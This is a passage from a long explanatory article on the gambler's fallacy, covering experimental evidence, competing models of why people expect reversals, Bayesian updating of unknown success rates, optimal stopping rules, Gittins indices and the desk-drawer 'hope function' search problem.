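| The 2026 reanalysis | Same data as Xiang and colleagues | Reversal | Reversal |

The evidence for the fallacy in point predictions is strong. It is less certain that the fallacy also distorts probability judgments, though the current evidence leans towards some effect, at least for a mechanical device with a known 50% rate. Three of the five rows rest on a single set of data, and a new experiment with more long streaks would be more informative than reanalysing the old data.

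### Grouping the outcomes

People may expect a reversal only when they see the next outcome as part of the same series as the last ones. Choi and colleagues describe two earlier tests of this idea. In 2003, Christopher Roney and Lana Trick showed people six coin tosses and asked them to predict the next. People expected a reversal when the next toss was the seventh in the same block, but not when it was the first in a new block. In 2015, Roney and Sansone showed people 12 tosses that ended either with an unbroken run, such as THHH, or with a run that had just been broken, such as HHHT. Both versions contained eight of one outcome and four of the other. Only people who saw the unbroken run expected a reversal, so the overall imbalance was not enough to produce the fallacy.

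Choi and colleagues repeated both tests with 133 students and concluded that separating outcomes weakens both the gambler's fallacy and the belief that streaks will continue. In the test with blocks, they grouped students by their predictions when the next toss was in the same block. The 32 students who mostly predicted reversals expected a streak to continue in 30% of those predictions, compared with 50% when the next toss began a new block. Among the 65 who mostly predicted continuation, the figure fell from 75% to 55%.

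Much of this change would probably have happened anyway, because each student made only eight predictions of each kind. If all the students had guessed at random, some would have predicted reversals more often than not by luck. On average, those students would have expected continuation in 31% of these predictions and 50% of the next set, whatever the blocks looked like. The students who predicted reversals behaved almost exactly like this, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of grouping.

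Among all 133 students, 57% of predictions within a block and 53% across blocks were that a streak would continue, so grouping may have a small effect on the belief in continuing streaks. Roney and colleagues did not sort people by their own answers first, so their earlier experiments are better evidence that grouping weakens the gambler's fallacy.

*Mislearning from Censored Data* describes a 2010 study in which Greg Barron and Stephen Leider found that the fallacy was stronger when people saw a streak one outcome at a time than when they learned all the outcomes at once. Someone who keeps trying for something sees her misses one at a time, so their result suggests she is more prone to the fallacy than if she saw them all together. In *The number of available sample observations modulates gambler's fallacy in betting behaviors*, Wang and Li (2025) report that the number of past outcomes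 people can see also affects how strongly the fallacy shows in their bets.

### When the success is rare

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from coins, roulette colours and other events with a chance near 50%. Even Rao and Hastie's most uneven cages gave the rarer colour a 25% chance. People may react differently to misses when the chance of success is 5%. Ten misses in a row then happen about 60% of the time, so they don't look strange the way ten tails in a row do.

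Point predictions would also be of little use for studying rare successes. A player who wrongly thinks the chance of a seven has risen from 5% to 30% should still predict a miss, just like a player who knows it is still 5%. An experiment would need to ask for probabilities, or measure how much people would pay for another try.

The best current evidence about rare events comes from gambling. In Maryland, bettors avoided a number with a 1 in 1,000 chance after it won, but went back to it within months. A single roulette number has a 1 in 37 or 38 chance, and players disagree about whether to follow or avoid one that has come up often. In Italy, a very long absence can make a number the most popular in the country. These cases test different things, since the Maryland and roulette players were reacting to recent successes and the Italians to a dry spell.

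The Italian case is therefore the closest to that of the player who has missed 60 times, but Italian players can look up how long it has been since each number was drawn. In most other activities, people have to rely on their memory of how often they have missed.

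## Why people expect reversals, and whether they are wrong to

The most influential explanation of the gambler's fallacy is the law of small numbers, the mistaken belief that a short sequence should closely match the long-run rate. Tversky and Kahneman (1971) named it in *Belief in the law of small numbers*. In one of their examples, the average IQ of the eighth graders in a city is 100. A researcher picks 50 of them at random, and the first child she tests has an IQ of 150. She should expect an average of 101 for all 50, because the expected average for the other 49 is still 100.

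Suppose children average 100 on a test, and the first of 50 children picked at random scores 150. What average should we expect for all 50? Many people say 100. The right answer is 101, because the other 49 children should still average 100, and the first child's extra 50 points, spread over 50 children, raise the average by one point. An answer of 100 makes sense only if the other children will score a little below average to make up for the first. When researchers put the question to 22 people, 13 said 100 and three said 101.

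People who think this way pay too little attention to sample size. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, argue that people judge how likely a sample is by how much it resembles the population it came from, and that this resemblance does not depend on the sample's size. They asked students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Only 22% chose the smaller hospital, the correct answer. Such days should make up about 15% of the year there, compared with about 7% at the larger one.

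Training does not remove the belief. Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that a further group of 10 would also give one. The typical answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents came close to it.

### Draws from an urn that runs out

The law of small numbers explains why people expect a correction, but not how large a correction they expect. *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000) models its size. The believer treats independent tries as draws without replacement from an urn of N balls, of which θN are successes, where θ is the true success rate. After a miss, she thinks the chance of success has risen from θ to θN/(N − 1), because one ball is gone and all the success balls remain. After a success, she thinks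 it has fallen to (θN − 1)/(N − 1). The fallacy is stronger when the urn is smaller, and in a huge urn one ball makes so little difference that she reasons almost correctly.

Rabin assumes that the believer imagines a fresh urn after every two draws, which keeps the mathematics manageable but limits the effect of a long dry spell. The effect is easier to see in a simplified case without refills. An urn with 20 balls, one of them a success, matches the die's 5% chance of a seven. After ten misses, ten balls remain, including the success, so the believer puts the chance on the next draw at 10%, although the chance on a real die is still 5%.

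Now suppose she does not know whether the success rate is 5% or 10%, and starts out thinking the two equally likely. Her urn then holds either one success among 20 balls or two. The chance of drawing ten misses is 10/20, or 50%, if it holds one success, and (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or 23.7%, if it holds two. Ten misses therefore leave her 0.5/(0.5 + 0.237), or 68%, confident that the rate is 5%. Someone who knows the tries are independent would compare 0.95¹⁰ with 0.9¹⁰ and end up 63% confident.

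| Misses so far | Believer's chance of success on the next draw, if she knows the rate is 5% | Believer's confidence that an unknown rate is 5%, not 10% | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 58% | 57% |
| 10 | 10% | 68% | 63% |
| 15 | 20% | 83% | 69% |
| 19 | 100% | 100% | 74% |

The believer draws too strong a conclusion about the rate because she underestimates how often chance alone produces a dry spell. She thinks an urn with two successes should have produced one by now, so the misses seem to show that it held only one. The same belief makes her think both that a success is due and that the activity is less promising than she had hoped. She can hold both thoughts because the first is about the next draw and the second is about the long run. After ten misses at the unknown rate, she puts the chance of success on the next draw at 13%, up from 7.5%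 at the start, while the correct figure has fallen to 6.8%.

Her swing from expecting a success to giving up on one is sharper if she allows that success may be impossible. Say she starts out thinking the urn is equally likely to hold one success among its 20 balls or none. After k misses, her chance of success on the next draw is 1/(40 − k), which rises from 2.5% on the first draw to 4.8% on the twentieth. If that draw also misses, the urn is empty and she is certain it never held a success. Yet 20 straight misses are common when each draw really has a 5% chance of success, and a correct reasoner who began with the same doubt would still think there was a 26% chance that success was possible.

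In Rabin's example, a financial analyst is equally likely to be bad, average or good, with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of a successful year. After two successful years in a row, the chance that the analyst is good is 9/14, or 64%. Someone who believes in the law of small numbers, and treats the years as draws without replacement from an urn of four balls, puts it at 75%. If she looks at many analysts for two years each, she will see more streaks than she expects from average analysts, and conclude that some are very good and others very bad even if all of them are average.

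In Rabin's model, quitting early can also keep a false belief alive. Suppose an investor drops an analyst who starts badly but stays with one who starts well. She will eventually learn that the second analyst is only average, but never that she judged the first too harshly, so she comes to believe that analysts are worse on average than they are.

An unpublished experiment by Gold and Hester, which Rabin describes, suggests some caution about taking the urn literally. Students watched a coin that had apparently landed red four times in a row. They could take 70 points for certain or bet on the next flip for 100. The experimenters told half of them that they would win the bet on red, and the other half that they would win on black.

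| | Took the certain points when only red would win | Took the certain points when only black would win |
|---|---|---|
| Next flip straight away | 24 of 29 | 8 of 30 |
| Next flip after a 24-minute break | 18 of 32 | 13 of 29 |

Students who bet straight away clearly thought black was due. After the break, the belief was much weaker. Waiting does not put balls back into an urn, so these students seem to have been thinking of something more like fatigue, as if the coin had rested. The urn model still predicts the direction of the error, and in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie favour an explanation of their results based on Rabin's version of the law of small numbers.

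### Why long runs seem likely to continue

Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, extend the idea to sources that may change. Each outcome in their model is the sum of an underlying state, such as the ability of the managers who run an investment fund, and luck. The luck is independent from one period to the next, but the believer thinks it reverses. They write the believer's expectation for the next piece of luck as

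−α(s₁ + δs₂ + δ²s₃ + …),

where s₁ is the most recent piece of luck, s₂ the one before, and so on. The number α sets the strength of the expected reversal, and δ sets how quickly the influence of older outcomes fades.

They estimated α and δ from an earlier study in which people wrote out imaginary coin tosses. After three heads in a row, people wrote another head only 30% of the time. Changing the last toss from heads to tails raised the chance that they would write heads next by about 20 percentage points. Changing the toss before that raised it by 12 points, and changing the third-to-last raised it by 9. These figures give an α of about 0.2 and a δ of about 0.7.

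Suppose all fund managers are equally able, so a fund's results are pure luck. Someone who believes in the gambler's fallacy sees more streaks than she thinks luck can produce. If she is sure that managers usually stay for more than one period, she concludes from the extra streaks that managers differ in ability and that a better or worse one has recently joined. After a short run of bad results, she mostly expects luck to turn. Each further bad result makes her more confident that the fund has a bad manager, and after a long enough run she expects the bad results to continue.

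This explains the shift from "it is due" to "it is hopeless" more naturally than the urn does, but the shift depends on what the believer thinks can change. If she allows that each result might come from a completely new manager, she ends up predicting correctly, because she does not expect one manager's luck to make up for another's. If she is certain that the source never changes, as with a die, she cannot attribute a long run to a change, so she keeps expecting a reversal. The model therefore fits the finding that people expect reversals from a bingo cage and continuation from an investment analyst.

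All of these models treat the tries as independent and anyone who expects a reversal as mistaken. Noor and Payró (2026), in *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy*, point out that loan officers, traders and judges usually have no known random process to check their beliefs against. Noor and Payró define an expectation of reversal using only a person's own predictions.

Noor and Payró start from the observation that people react to an excess of one outcome, even without a streak. After HHHHTH, someone may still think tails is due. For any history of tosses, they calculate the share of heads if the next toss is heads and the share if it is tails, then take the midpoint. Suppose someone never expects heads after a history with a higher midpoint than one after which she expects tails. Noor and Payró prove that, given a mild technical condition, she behaves as if she expected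 each toss to bring the share of heads closer to a fixed benchmark. The benchmark need not be the coin's real rate, and there may not be a real rate. This result describes the belief but doesn't show whether it is reasonable. Other researchers have argued that it often is.

### Limited experience of random sequences

Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, argue that the gambler's fallacy reflects what people actually see. They start from the claims that people see only limited stretches of any random sequence and can hold only about four outcomes in short-term memory. People therefore experience a sequence through a small window that slides along one outcome at a time.

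Some patterns are more likely than others to appear in a short stretch of tosses. A fair coin tossed 20 times has a 75% chance of producing HHHT somewhere but only a 48% chance of producing HHHH. Both patterns occur about 1.06 times on average in 20 tosses, but HHHH comes in clusters. Five heads in a row contain it twice, so more of the 20-toss sequences have none. The first HHHT takes 16 tosses to appear on average, and the first HHHH takes 30. The wait for HHHH is longer because someone who has three heads and then tosses tails has to start again, whereas someone waiting for HHHT who tosses a fourth head still has three heads in a row.

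A person who bets, before any tosses, that HHHT will appear at least once in 20 is more likely to win than a person who bets on HHHH. But once three heads have appeared, tails is still only 50% likely, and each pattern needs just one more toss. Sun and Wang (2010) distinguish how often a pattern recurs from how long it takes to first appear in *Gambler's fallacy, hot hand belief, and the time of patterns*. With a fair coin, all patterns of the same length recur equally often, but streaks take longest to appear for the first time.

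After a critical comment on their paper, Hahn and Warren (2010) defended a more modest claim in *Why three heads are a better bet than four*, that the fallacy is a less serious error than it seems, given people's experience. In *Postscript* they add that the result requires both limited experience and overlapping windows. If people split the tosses into separate blocks of four, every pattern would be equally common.

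Farmer, Warren and Hahn, in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, tested the account on 118 people. Each person wrote out 200 imaginary coin tosses, watched a random sequence of 200 tosses that was the same for everyone, and then wrote out 200 more imaginary ones. People watched the sequence in two blocks of 100, 20 blocks of 10, or 40 blocks of five, with a break of about a second between blocks. Those who watched shorter blocks saw fewer long runs, because the breaks split them.

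At first, people typically wrote HHHT twice as often as HHHH. In the group with blocks of 100, the ratio of HHHH to HHHT rose from 0.42 to 0.77, where 1 would be correct. In the group with blocks of five, it rose only from 0.40 to 0.45. Blocks of 10 also brought a significant improvement. The difference between the groups was small but statistically significant. It supports the claim that people's idea of randomness depends on how they encounter random sequences, which is hard to explain by a fixed false belief alone.

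The experiment may not have measured the gambler's fallacy. Farmer and colleagues also asked people directly what was more likely after five heads. The roughly 20% who said tails had written much the same sequences as everyone else. Someone can write sequences with too few long runs and still believe that the next toss is 50–50.

The account helps explain where a belief like Rabin's urn might come from, though the belief is still mistaken. Farmer and colleagues show that a short run of draws looks almost the same with or without replacement, so someone who learned only by watching would find it very hard to tell the two apart.

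### The average share of heads after a head

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found that in a finite sequence of fair coin tosses, the share of heads among the tosses that follow a head is on average less than a half. If you toss a coin three times and write down each result that comes straight after a head, two of the eight equally likely sequences leave you with nothing to write down. Across the other six, the share of heads averages 5/12.

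| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT, TTH | None | None |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | ½ |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six shares add up to 2½, so their average is 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair. Across the six sequences, eight tosses follow a head, and four of those eight are heads. The average share is below half because it gives each sequence the same weight, so the two heads in HHH count no more than the single tail in THT.

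Miller and Sanjurjo prove that in a finite sequence of independent tries, the expected share of successes right after a streak of successes is lower than the true success rate. This holds for any success rate and streak length, as long as the sequence is at least two tries longer than the streak. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is 35%. They illustrate the effect with a lottery ticket that seems to be worth $5 but is worth only $4. The seller tosses a fair coin four times and notes each toss that follows a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the noted tosses are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or no toss follows a head, the seller starts again.

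The same effect had misled researchers. The 1985 study that called the basketball "hot hand" an illusion compared how often players scored after streaks of hits and after streaks of misses, on the assumption that the two rates would be equal if there was no hot hand. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, they found a hot hand in the same data.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?*, suggest that the bias may explain how belief in the law of small numbers survives experience. If a roulette player remembers each session as the percentage of reds that were followed by another red, and gives every session equal weight, her average will be less than half. To do this she has to ignore how many spins each percentage is based on, as people who neglect sample size would. Her percentages would be accurate, but they describe finished sessions.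 They give her no edge on the next spin, because she does not know how the rest of the session will go.

### Being unsure how the process works

Dorst (2024), in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, goes further and argues that people who reason correctly will tend to expect reversals if they start out unsure how the outcomes arise. The example is an office car park where a Prius and a Jeep compete for the best space, and each gets it half of the time. A worker who watches them considers three possibilities:

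- The process is steady, and each car has an independent 50% chance every day.
- The process is switchy, and a run by one car makes the other more likely to win next, perhaps because drivers who lose leave home earlier the next day.
- The process is sticky, and a run makes its own continuation more likely, perhaps because drivers who lose become disheartened.

Her prediction is an average of the predictions under the three possibilities, weighted by her confidence in each. If she is more confident in the switchy process than in the sticky one, she will expect a run to end. According to the argument, random data tend to make her more confident in the switchy process, even if she begins by thinking the two equally likely.

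This is because both alternatives differ more from a steady process as a run gets longer. A switchy process tends to cut its runs short, so its chances keep returning to near 50%. A sticky process tends to prolong its runs, so it moves further from what a steady process would produce. Random data therefore look more like switchy data than sticky data, and they rule out the sticky process faster. In simulations for a shorter version of the article, Dorst finds that after 50 outcomes the average confidence is 83% in steady, 14% in switchy and 3% in sticky. On average, the worker puts the chance of a switch at 51.4%.

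A person with perfect memory and enough data would eventually settle on the steady process. If she can remember only a limited stretch, she will always lean towards expecting a switch. The theory also predicts that she will expect long runs to continue, because a long run is strong evidence that the process is sticky, meaning that outcomes tend to repeat.

A lean of 1.4 percentage points toward reversal is small, but someone who always predicts the outcome they think more likely would predict a reversal every time. This fits the evidence that the fallacy shows up more clearly in predictions of the next outcome than in probability judgments. The lean could not explain a belief that a reversal is much more likely than not.

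The result also depends on which possibilities the worker considers. Suppose that only yesterday's winner matters, so that a switchy process always has a 60% chance of changing and a sticky one always has a 40% chance. Random data contain as many changes as repeats on average, so they count equally against both, and the worker no longer leans towards expecting a change. If the effects built up while the cars alternated, instead of while one car kept winning, the worker would lean towards expecting a repeat. Dorst's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that effects build up over runs as much as on correct reasoning. That assumption is plausible for anything that tires or gathers momentum, and Dorst argues that such processes are common.

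Whether the worker's lean is an error also depends on which processes she faces. If switchy, steady and sticky processes occurred as often as she assumes, her predictions would be right on average across all of them. They look biased only because every process in the simulation is steady. This supports Dorst's view that she is not irrational. She is also not committing the gambler's fallacy as defined here, because she has no good reason to know that the tries are independent.

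### Someone who knows that the tries are independent

None of these defences applies to someone who knows that the tries are independent and the rate is fixed. Limited experience could explain why she feels that a seven is due, but what she knows about the tries is better evidence than her experience. Dorst replies that anyone who really knew the tries were independent would know that a switch is no more likely after a run, so people who expect a switch must lack the knowledge or fail to use it. On this view, there is little evidence that anyone commits the fallacy in the strict sense.

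Experimenters can tell people that draws are independent but cannot make them believe it. Noor and Payró mention work showing that distrusting what one has heard about a process can lead to the same predictions as misunderstanding randomness. Dorst notes that slot machines can change their payout rates, that some roulette wheels are slightly biased, and that a tossed coin lands with its starting side up about 51% of the time.

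These doubts are not a reason to expect reversals, though. A possible bias is a reason to expect repeats, and the coin's tendency could favour either side, depending on how the person picks it up for the next toss. People have little reason to suspect that a die compensates for its past results.

People's answers also suggest that many of them feel a reversal is due even though they know the odds have not changed. After five heads, 80% of participants in the experiment by Farmer and colleagues said they would bet on tails. Three quarters of these also said that heads and tails were equally likely, so they were following a hunch that did not lower their chances of winning. Of all participants, 87% found it counterintuitive that a run of heads does not make tails more likely. Most of them seem to have been able to overrule this feeling when asked about the odds. The 20% who said that tails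 was more likely were wrong about a fair coin.

### What the accounts predict when success is rare

Almost all of this work concerns coins and other even chances, but the theories' predictions diverge when success is rare. The table shows what chance of a seven a player would expect under each theory after ten misses with the twenty-sided die. The correct chance is 5%. The figures come from applying each theory's formulas to the die, a calculation that does not appear in the original papers.

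| Account | Expected chance of a seven after ten misses |
|---|---|
| Rabin, with a new urn of 20 balls after every two draws | 5% (5.3% after an odd number of misses) |
| One urn of 20 balls, without refills | 10% |
| Rabin and Vayanos, with the numbers estimated from coin tosses | About 8% |
| Noor and Payró, with a benchmark of 5% | At least 50% |
| Hahn and Warren, with a window of four rolls | No increase |
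| Miller and Sanjurjo, for someone who averages over sets of 20 rolls | About 12% |
| Dorst | Depends on the possibilities she considers |

The figure for Noor and Payró is the least believable. A seven on the eleventh roll would bring the share of sevens to 9.1%, which is closer to 5% than the 0% left by another miss. Their condition therefore requires the player to think a seven is at least as likely as a miss. This is sensible for a coin, where the two outcomes start out equally likely, but few people are likely to think that a one-in-twenty chance has become an even one after ten rolls. The formula from Rabin and Vayanos also has a problem, because after a seven it gives a negative chance of another. It assumes that outcomes vary smoothly around an average, as investment returns do.

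Hahn and Warren's account does not support the feeling that a seven is due. A set of 20 rolls almost always includes four misses in a row, but only 57% of sets include three misses followed by a seven. Someone who learned from sets this small would therefore correctly expect a miss after a run of misses.

Miller and Sanjurjo's effect, by contrast, gets stronger as the run of misses grows. In sets of 20 rolls, the share of sevens among rolls that come straight after ten or more misses, averaged over the sets that have any such rolls, is about 12%. For rolls that follow at least one miss, the average share is 5.3%, the same as for the second draw from Rabin's urn. The two match because a completed set of 20 contains a fixed number of sevens, in an order like that of a shuffled pack. A player who looks back over complete sets is in effect looking at draws without replacement, but a player in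 the middle of a set is not.

Dorst's player learns slowly because successes are rare, with only one seven in 20 rolls on average. But a long dry spell is evidence against the idea that a success becomes due. Sixty misses in a row are more than 80 times as likely with the die as in the video game whose chance of success rises after every miss. A player who was unsure which of the two she faced should by then have almost stopped believing that her chances were rising. If she also thought that the process might be sticky, she would begin to expect more misses.

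The urn model predicts that people will go from thinking "it is due" to thinking "it is hopeless" as a dry spell grows, if success may be impossible. Dorst's model and that of Rabin and Vayanos predict the same if the source may change. But the Italians who bet on 53 kept betting after more than 170 draws without it. They knew that the number was in the drum and that its chance was the same at every draw, so they had little reason to think it hopeless. A person who is looking for a job or trying to publish a novel does not know her success rate, so she can much more easily conclude from a long dry spell that it is close to zero.

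## When misses are evidence, and when to stop

The player with the twenty-sided die knows her success rate, so she learns nothing about it from sixty misses. Someone applying for grants usually doesn't know her rate, so each rejection is a reason to lower her estimate. How far she should lower it depends on how much she knew when she started.

### Updating an unknown success rate

Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads probability over all the rates between 0 and 1. As a prior, it works as if the person had already seen a successes and b misses, so she puts the chance of success on her next try at a/(a + b). *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) gives the updating rule. After s successes in i tries, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + i − s). After n misses and no successes, her estimate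 is therefore

a/(a + b + n).

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Beta(a, b) gives each possible rate θ a weight proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. If the rate is θ, n misses in a row have probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Multiplying the two gives θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹, which is proportional to the weight under Beta(a, b + n).

Suppose Clara and Ruth are applying for grants, and both think an application has a 5% chance of success. Clara is mostly guessing, and her prior is Beta(1, 19). Ruth has heard how about 200 similar applications turned out, and her prior is Beta(10, 190). Clara thinks there is a 17% chance that her true success rate is below 1% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. Ruth considers both very unlikely for her own rate.

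| Misses so far | Known rate | Ruth's estimate | Clara's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 134 | 5% | 3.0% | 0.6% |

An estimate halves after a + b misses, which is 20 for Clara and 200 for Ruth. The more a person knew at the start, the less a dry spell should change her estimate, and someone who knows the rate exactly should not change it at all. Clara also has less reason to be surprised by a dry spell than someone who is certain the rate is 5%. Her prior gave a 49% chance of missing all of her first 20 tries, compared with 36% at a certain rate of 5%.

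Clara now has good reason to think her success rate is lower than she first guessed, so her discouragement is not the dry-spell illusion. The rate hasn't changed, but she never knew what it was. This reasoning assumes that her applications are much alike. If she rewrites her proposal after every rejection, the early ones are weaker evidence about her current chances.

### When to give up on a single prize

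Suppose a grant is worth 1,000, each application costs 30, and the search ends with the first success. A try is worth making while the estimated chance of success multiplied by the grant's value is greater than the cost, which here means while the estimate is above 3%.

At a known success rate of 5%, each try brings in 50 on average and costs 30, so misses are never a reason to stop. A person who keeps trying until she succeeds makes 20 tries on average, spends 600 and comes out 400 ahead. Even after 100 misses, she can expect to gain 400 by going on, because the 3,000 she has spent is lost either way.

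Clara's estimate after n misses is 1/(20 + n), which is 3.03% after 13 misses and 2.94% after 14, so she should stop after the fourteenth. Ruth's estimate, 10/(200 + n), first drops below 3% after 134 misses. In general, with a prize V and a cost c, the point to stop is after the smallest whole number of misses that is at least aV/c − a − b. If the grant were worth 2,000, Clara should stop after 47 misses.

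| | Known rate of 5% | Ruth | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after | Never | 134 misses | 14 misses |
| Chance of winning before stopping, given what she believes at the start | 100% | 99.5% | 42% |
| Average profit, given what she believes at the start | 400 | 337 | 103 |

Ruth will almost never reach her limit, but Clara often will. If Clara's true rate is 5%, she has a 49% chance of stopping without a success even though it was worth continuing. Her limit is still the best choice given what she knows. Under her prior, the chance of having no success after n tries is 19/(19 + n), which falls so slowly that her average wait for a success would be infinite if she never stopped.

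The method's weak point is the prior. Clara and Ruth begin with the same estimate and see the same misses, yet one should keep trying almost ten times as long as the other. A person in a dry spell can often learn more from how similar attempts have gone for other people than from a few more tries of her own.

### Why one try ahead is enough

Clara considers only the next try, although she could make many more. This rule works because her search ends with the first success, so she decides again only after a miss. Each miss lowers her estimate, so if the next try isn't worth making, no later one will be.

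Mathematicians call a problem like this monotone because once the one-step rule calls for stopping, it will call for stopping at every later point, whatever happens. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that the one-step rule is then the best possible when the number of tries is limited. The proof works backwards from the last try allowed. Without a limit, the result needs a further condition, which Clara's problem meets because the prize is finite and her total costs can only grow.

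In problems that are not monotone, the one-step rule can make a person stop too soon, but never too late. Suppose the reward is 1 for stopping now, 0 for stopping after one more step, and 2 for stopping after two more. Someone who looks only one step ahead stops at once and gets 1 instead of 2.

In the chapter's proofreading example, an author expects λ misprints, and each reading catches any remaining misprint with probability p. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, she should stop as soon as λp(1 − p)ⁿ is no greater than the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a missed misprint, where n is the number of readings so far. Unusually, this rule doesn't depend on how many misprints she has found. With 40 expected misprints, a catch rate of one half, and a reading that costs as much as three missed misprints, she should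 stop after three readings.

Under the Poisson assumption, the number of misprints she finds is independent of the number that remain, so the rule doesn't use it. She should plan on three readings even if the first turns up nothing. Her misses would matter if she were unsure of λ or p.

### When a success can lead to more

The one-step rule fails if Clara can win more than one grant, because a success would also raise her estimate of her chances on later tries. After 14 misses, her next application loses 0.59 on average. But if it succeeds, her estimate rises from 2.9% to 5.7%, and the application after that would earn an average profit of about 27. That possibility is worth 0.80 to her now, which is more than the 0.59 loss, so the next try is worth making.

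The benefit grows with the number of tries that could follow a success. Suppose that after a success she could make 100 more applications. After 34 misses, one more try on its own loses 11.5 on average. But it has a 1 in 54 chance of succeeding, and she could then expect to earn about 636 from the 100 later applications. That chance is worth 11.8, slightly more than the loss, so she should make at least 35 tries before giving up, compared with 14 when there is only one grant to win.

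Economists call this benefit the option value of learning. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) describes a gambler facing a slot machine that may be good or bad. A gambler playing alone should keep going for a while even when the next play loses money on average, because a win would be evidence that the machine is good.

In the standard model, as described in *The Gittins Index* (2025), a person has several coins with unknown chances of heads and flips them one at a time to collect as many heads as possible, with later heads counting for less. Each coin's Gittins index, named after the mathematician John Gittins, is the certain payment per flip that would be as good as going on with that coin. According to *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015), Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that the best policy is always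 to flip the coin with the highest index.

*Gittens Index* (2019), a page from a statistics training company, lists some index values from Gittins's 1979 paper for someone who counts each reward as worth three quarters of the one before. If she begins by thinking all rates equally likely, she estimates a 50% chance of heads, but the index is 62%. One miss lowers the estimate to 33% and the index to 43%, and a second lowers them to 25% and 32%. The index stays well above the estimate throughout.

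This reasoning changes when people can watch each other. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, model several players with a risky option that may produce successes at random times or none at all. Each player can learn from the others' tries without making them, so together they try too little. Hörner and Skrzypacz add that when all the players follow the same strategy and only a success is conclusive, the group makes no more tries in total than one person would alone, and spreads them over a longer time. If ten firms abandon the same idea, their decisions may therefore rest on no more evidence than a single firm would have gathered.

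### Searching a limited number of places

In some searches, each miss raises the chance that the next try will succeed but lowers the chance that the search will succeed at all. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, use the example of a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If it is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of the drawers. You open the drawers one by one.

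Imagine that the other 20% belongs to two extra drawers that you cannot open. The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. After you have found i drawers empty, 10 − i are left, and you can open 8 − i of them. The chance that the next drawer has the letter is 1/(10 − i), and the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − i)/(10 − i). For a desk with n drawers and a starting chance L, these chances are L/(n − iL) for the next drawer and (n − i)L/(n − iL) for the desk.

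| Drawers opened | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer | In the desk, if you forget which drawers you have opened | In the next drawer, if you forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

The last two columns describe an absent-minded professor who picks drawers at random and may open the same one twice. Both of her chances fall, as they do for someone rolling a die that may not have a seven. The chance for the next drawer rises only for a searcher who rules out places as she goes. If she is also certain that the letter is in the desk, that chance reaches 100% at the last drawer, as it does at the last card in a pack that must contain the ace of spades.

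Looking one try ahead can now lead a searcher to give up too soon. Suppose the letter is worth 1,000 and opening a drawer costs 110. The first drawer has a 10% chance of holding the letter, so opening it is worth 100, and by the one-step rule the search should never begin. But if the first drawer is empty, opening the second is worth 111, and each later drawer is worth more. A full search has an 80% chance of success and opens 5.2 drawers on average, at a cost of 572, for an average profit of 228. If the drawers cost the same and are equally likely to hold the letter, any search that is worth starting is worth continuing until the letter is found or every drawer has been opened.

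### What people say about the drawers

Falk and colleagues put this problem, and an equivalent one about waiting for a late bus that may have stopped running, to 61 college and high-school students. Each student answered one question about the chance of eventual success and one about the chance on the next try. Some questions asked for numbers and others only for the direction of change. Of the 61 students, 35 thought the chance of eventual success fell, 27 thought the chance on the next try rose, and only 12 thought both. Nobody got the numbers right.

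The most common mistake was to keep one probability fixed. Some students kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% no matter how many drawers turned out to be empty. One of them wrote "80%, and that's it!" Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10%, which leaves only a 10% chance that the letter is in the desk after seven empty drawers. The correct figure is 33%. About two thirds of all the answers fitted one of these two patterns.

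Several students justified a constant probability by comparing the desk to a lottery or a series of births. All of them had taken some introductory statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect that they had learned to avoid the gambler's fallacy and then applied the lesson too widely. Past rolls of a die can be ignored because the rolls are independent, but each empty drawer rules out one place where the letter could have been.

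Falk and colleagues then rewrote the problem with ten real drawers, two of them locked. Of 54 new students, 18 got it right. In another survey of 109 students, 44% correctly worked out the chance that the letter was in one of the unlocked drawers, and 67% did so for the next drawer. But none of these 163 students solved the bus problem that followed, although the arithmetic has the same form. The locked drawers helped students with the desk problem but didn't teach them a method they could use on other problems.

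Teigen and Keren reported a similar difficulty in 2007. In their problem, a bus leaves early on 10% of days and is more than ten minutes late on another 10%. A passenger who arrives on time has waited ten minutes without seeing it. Her chance of still catching it is 50%, since the bus is equally likely to have left early or to be running late, but most people said 10% or 90%.

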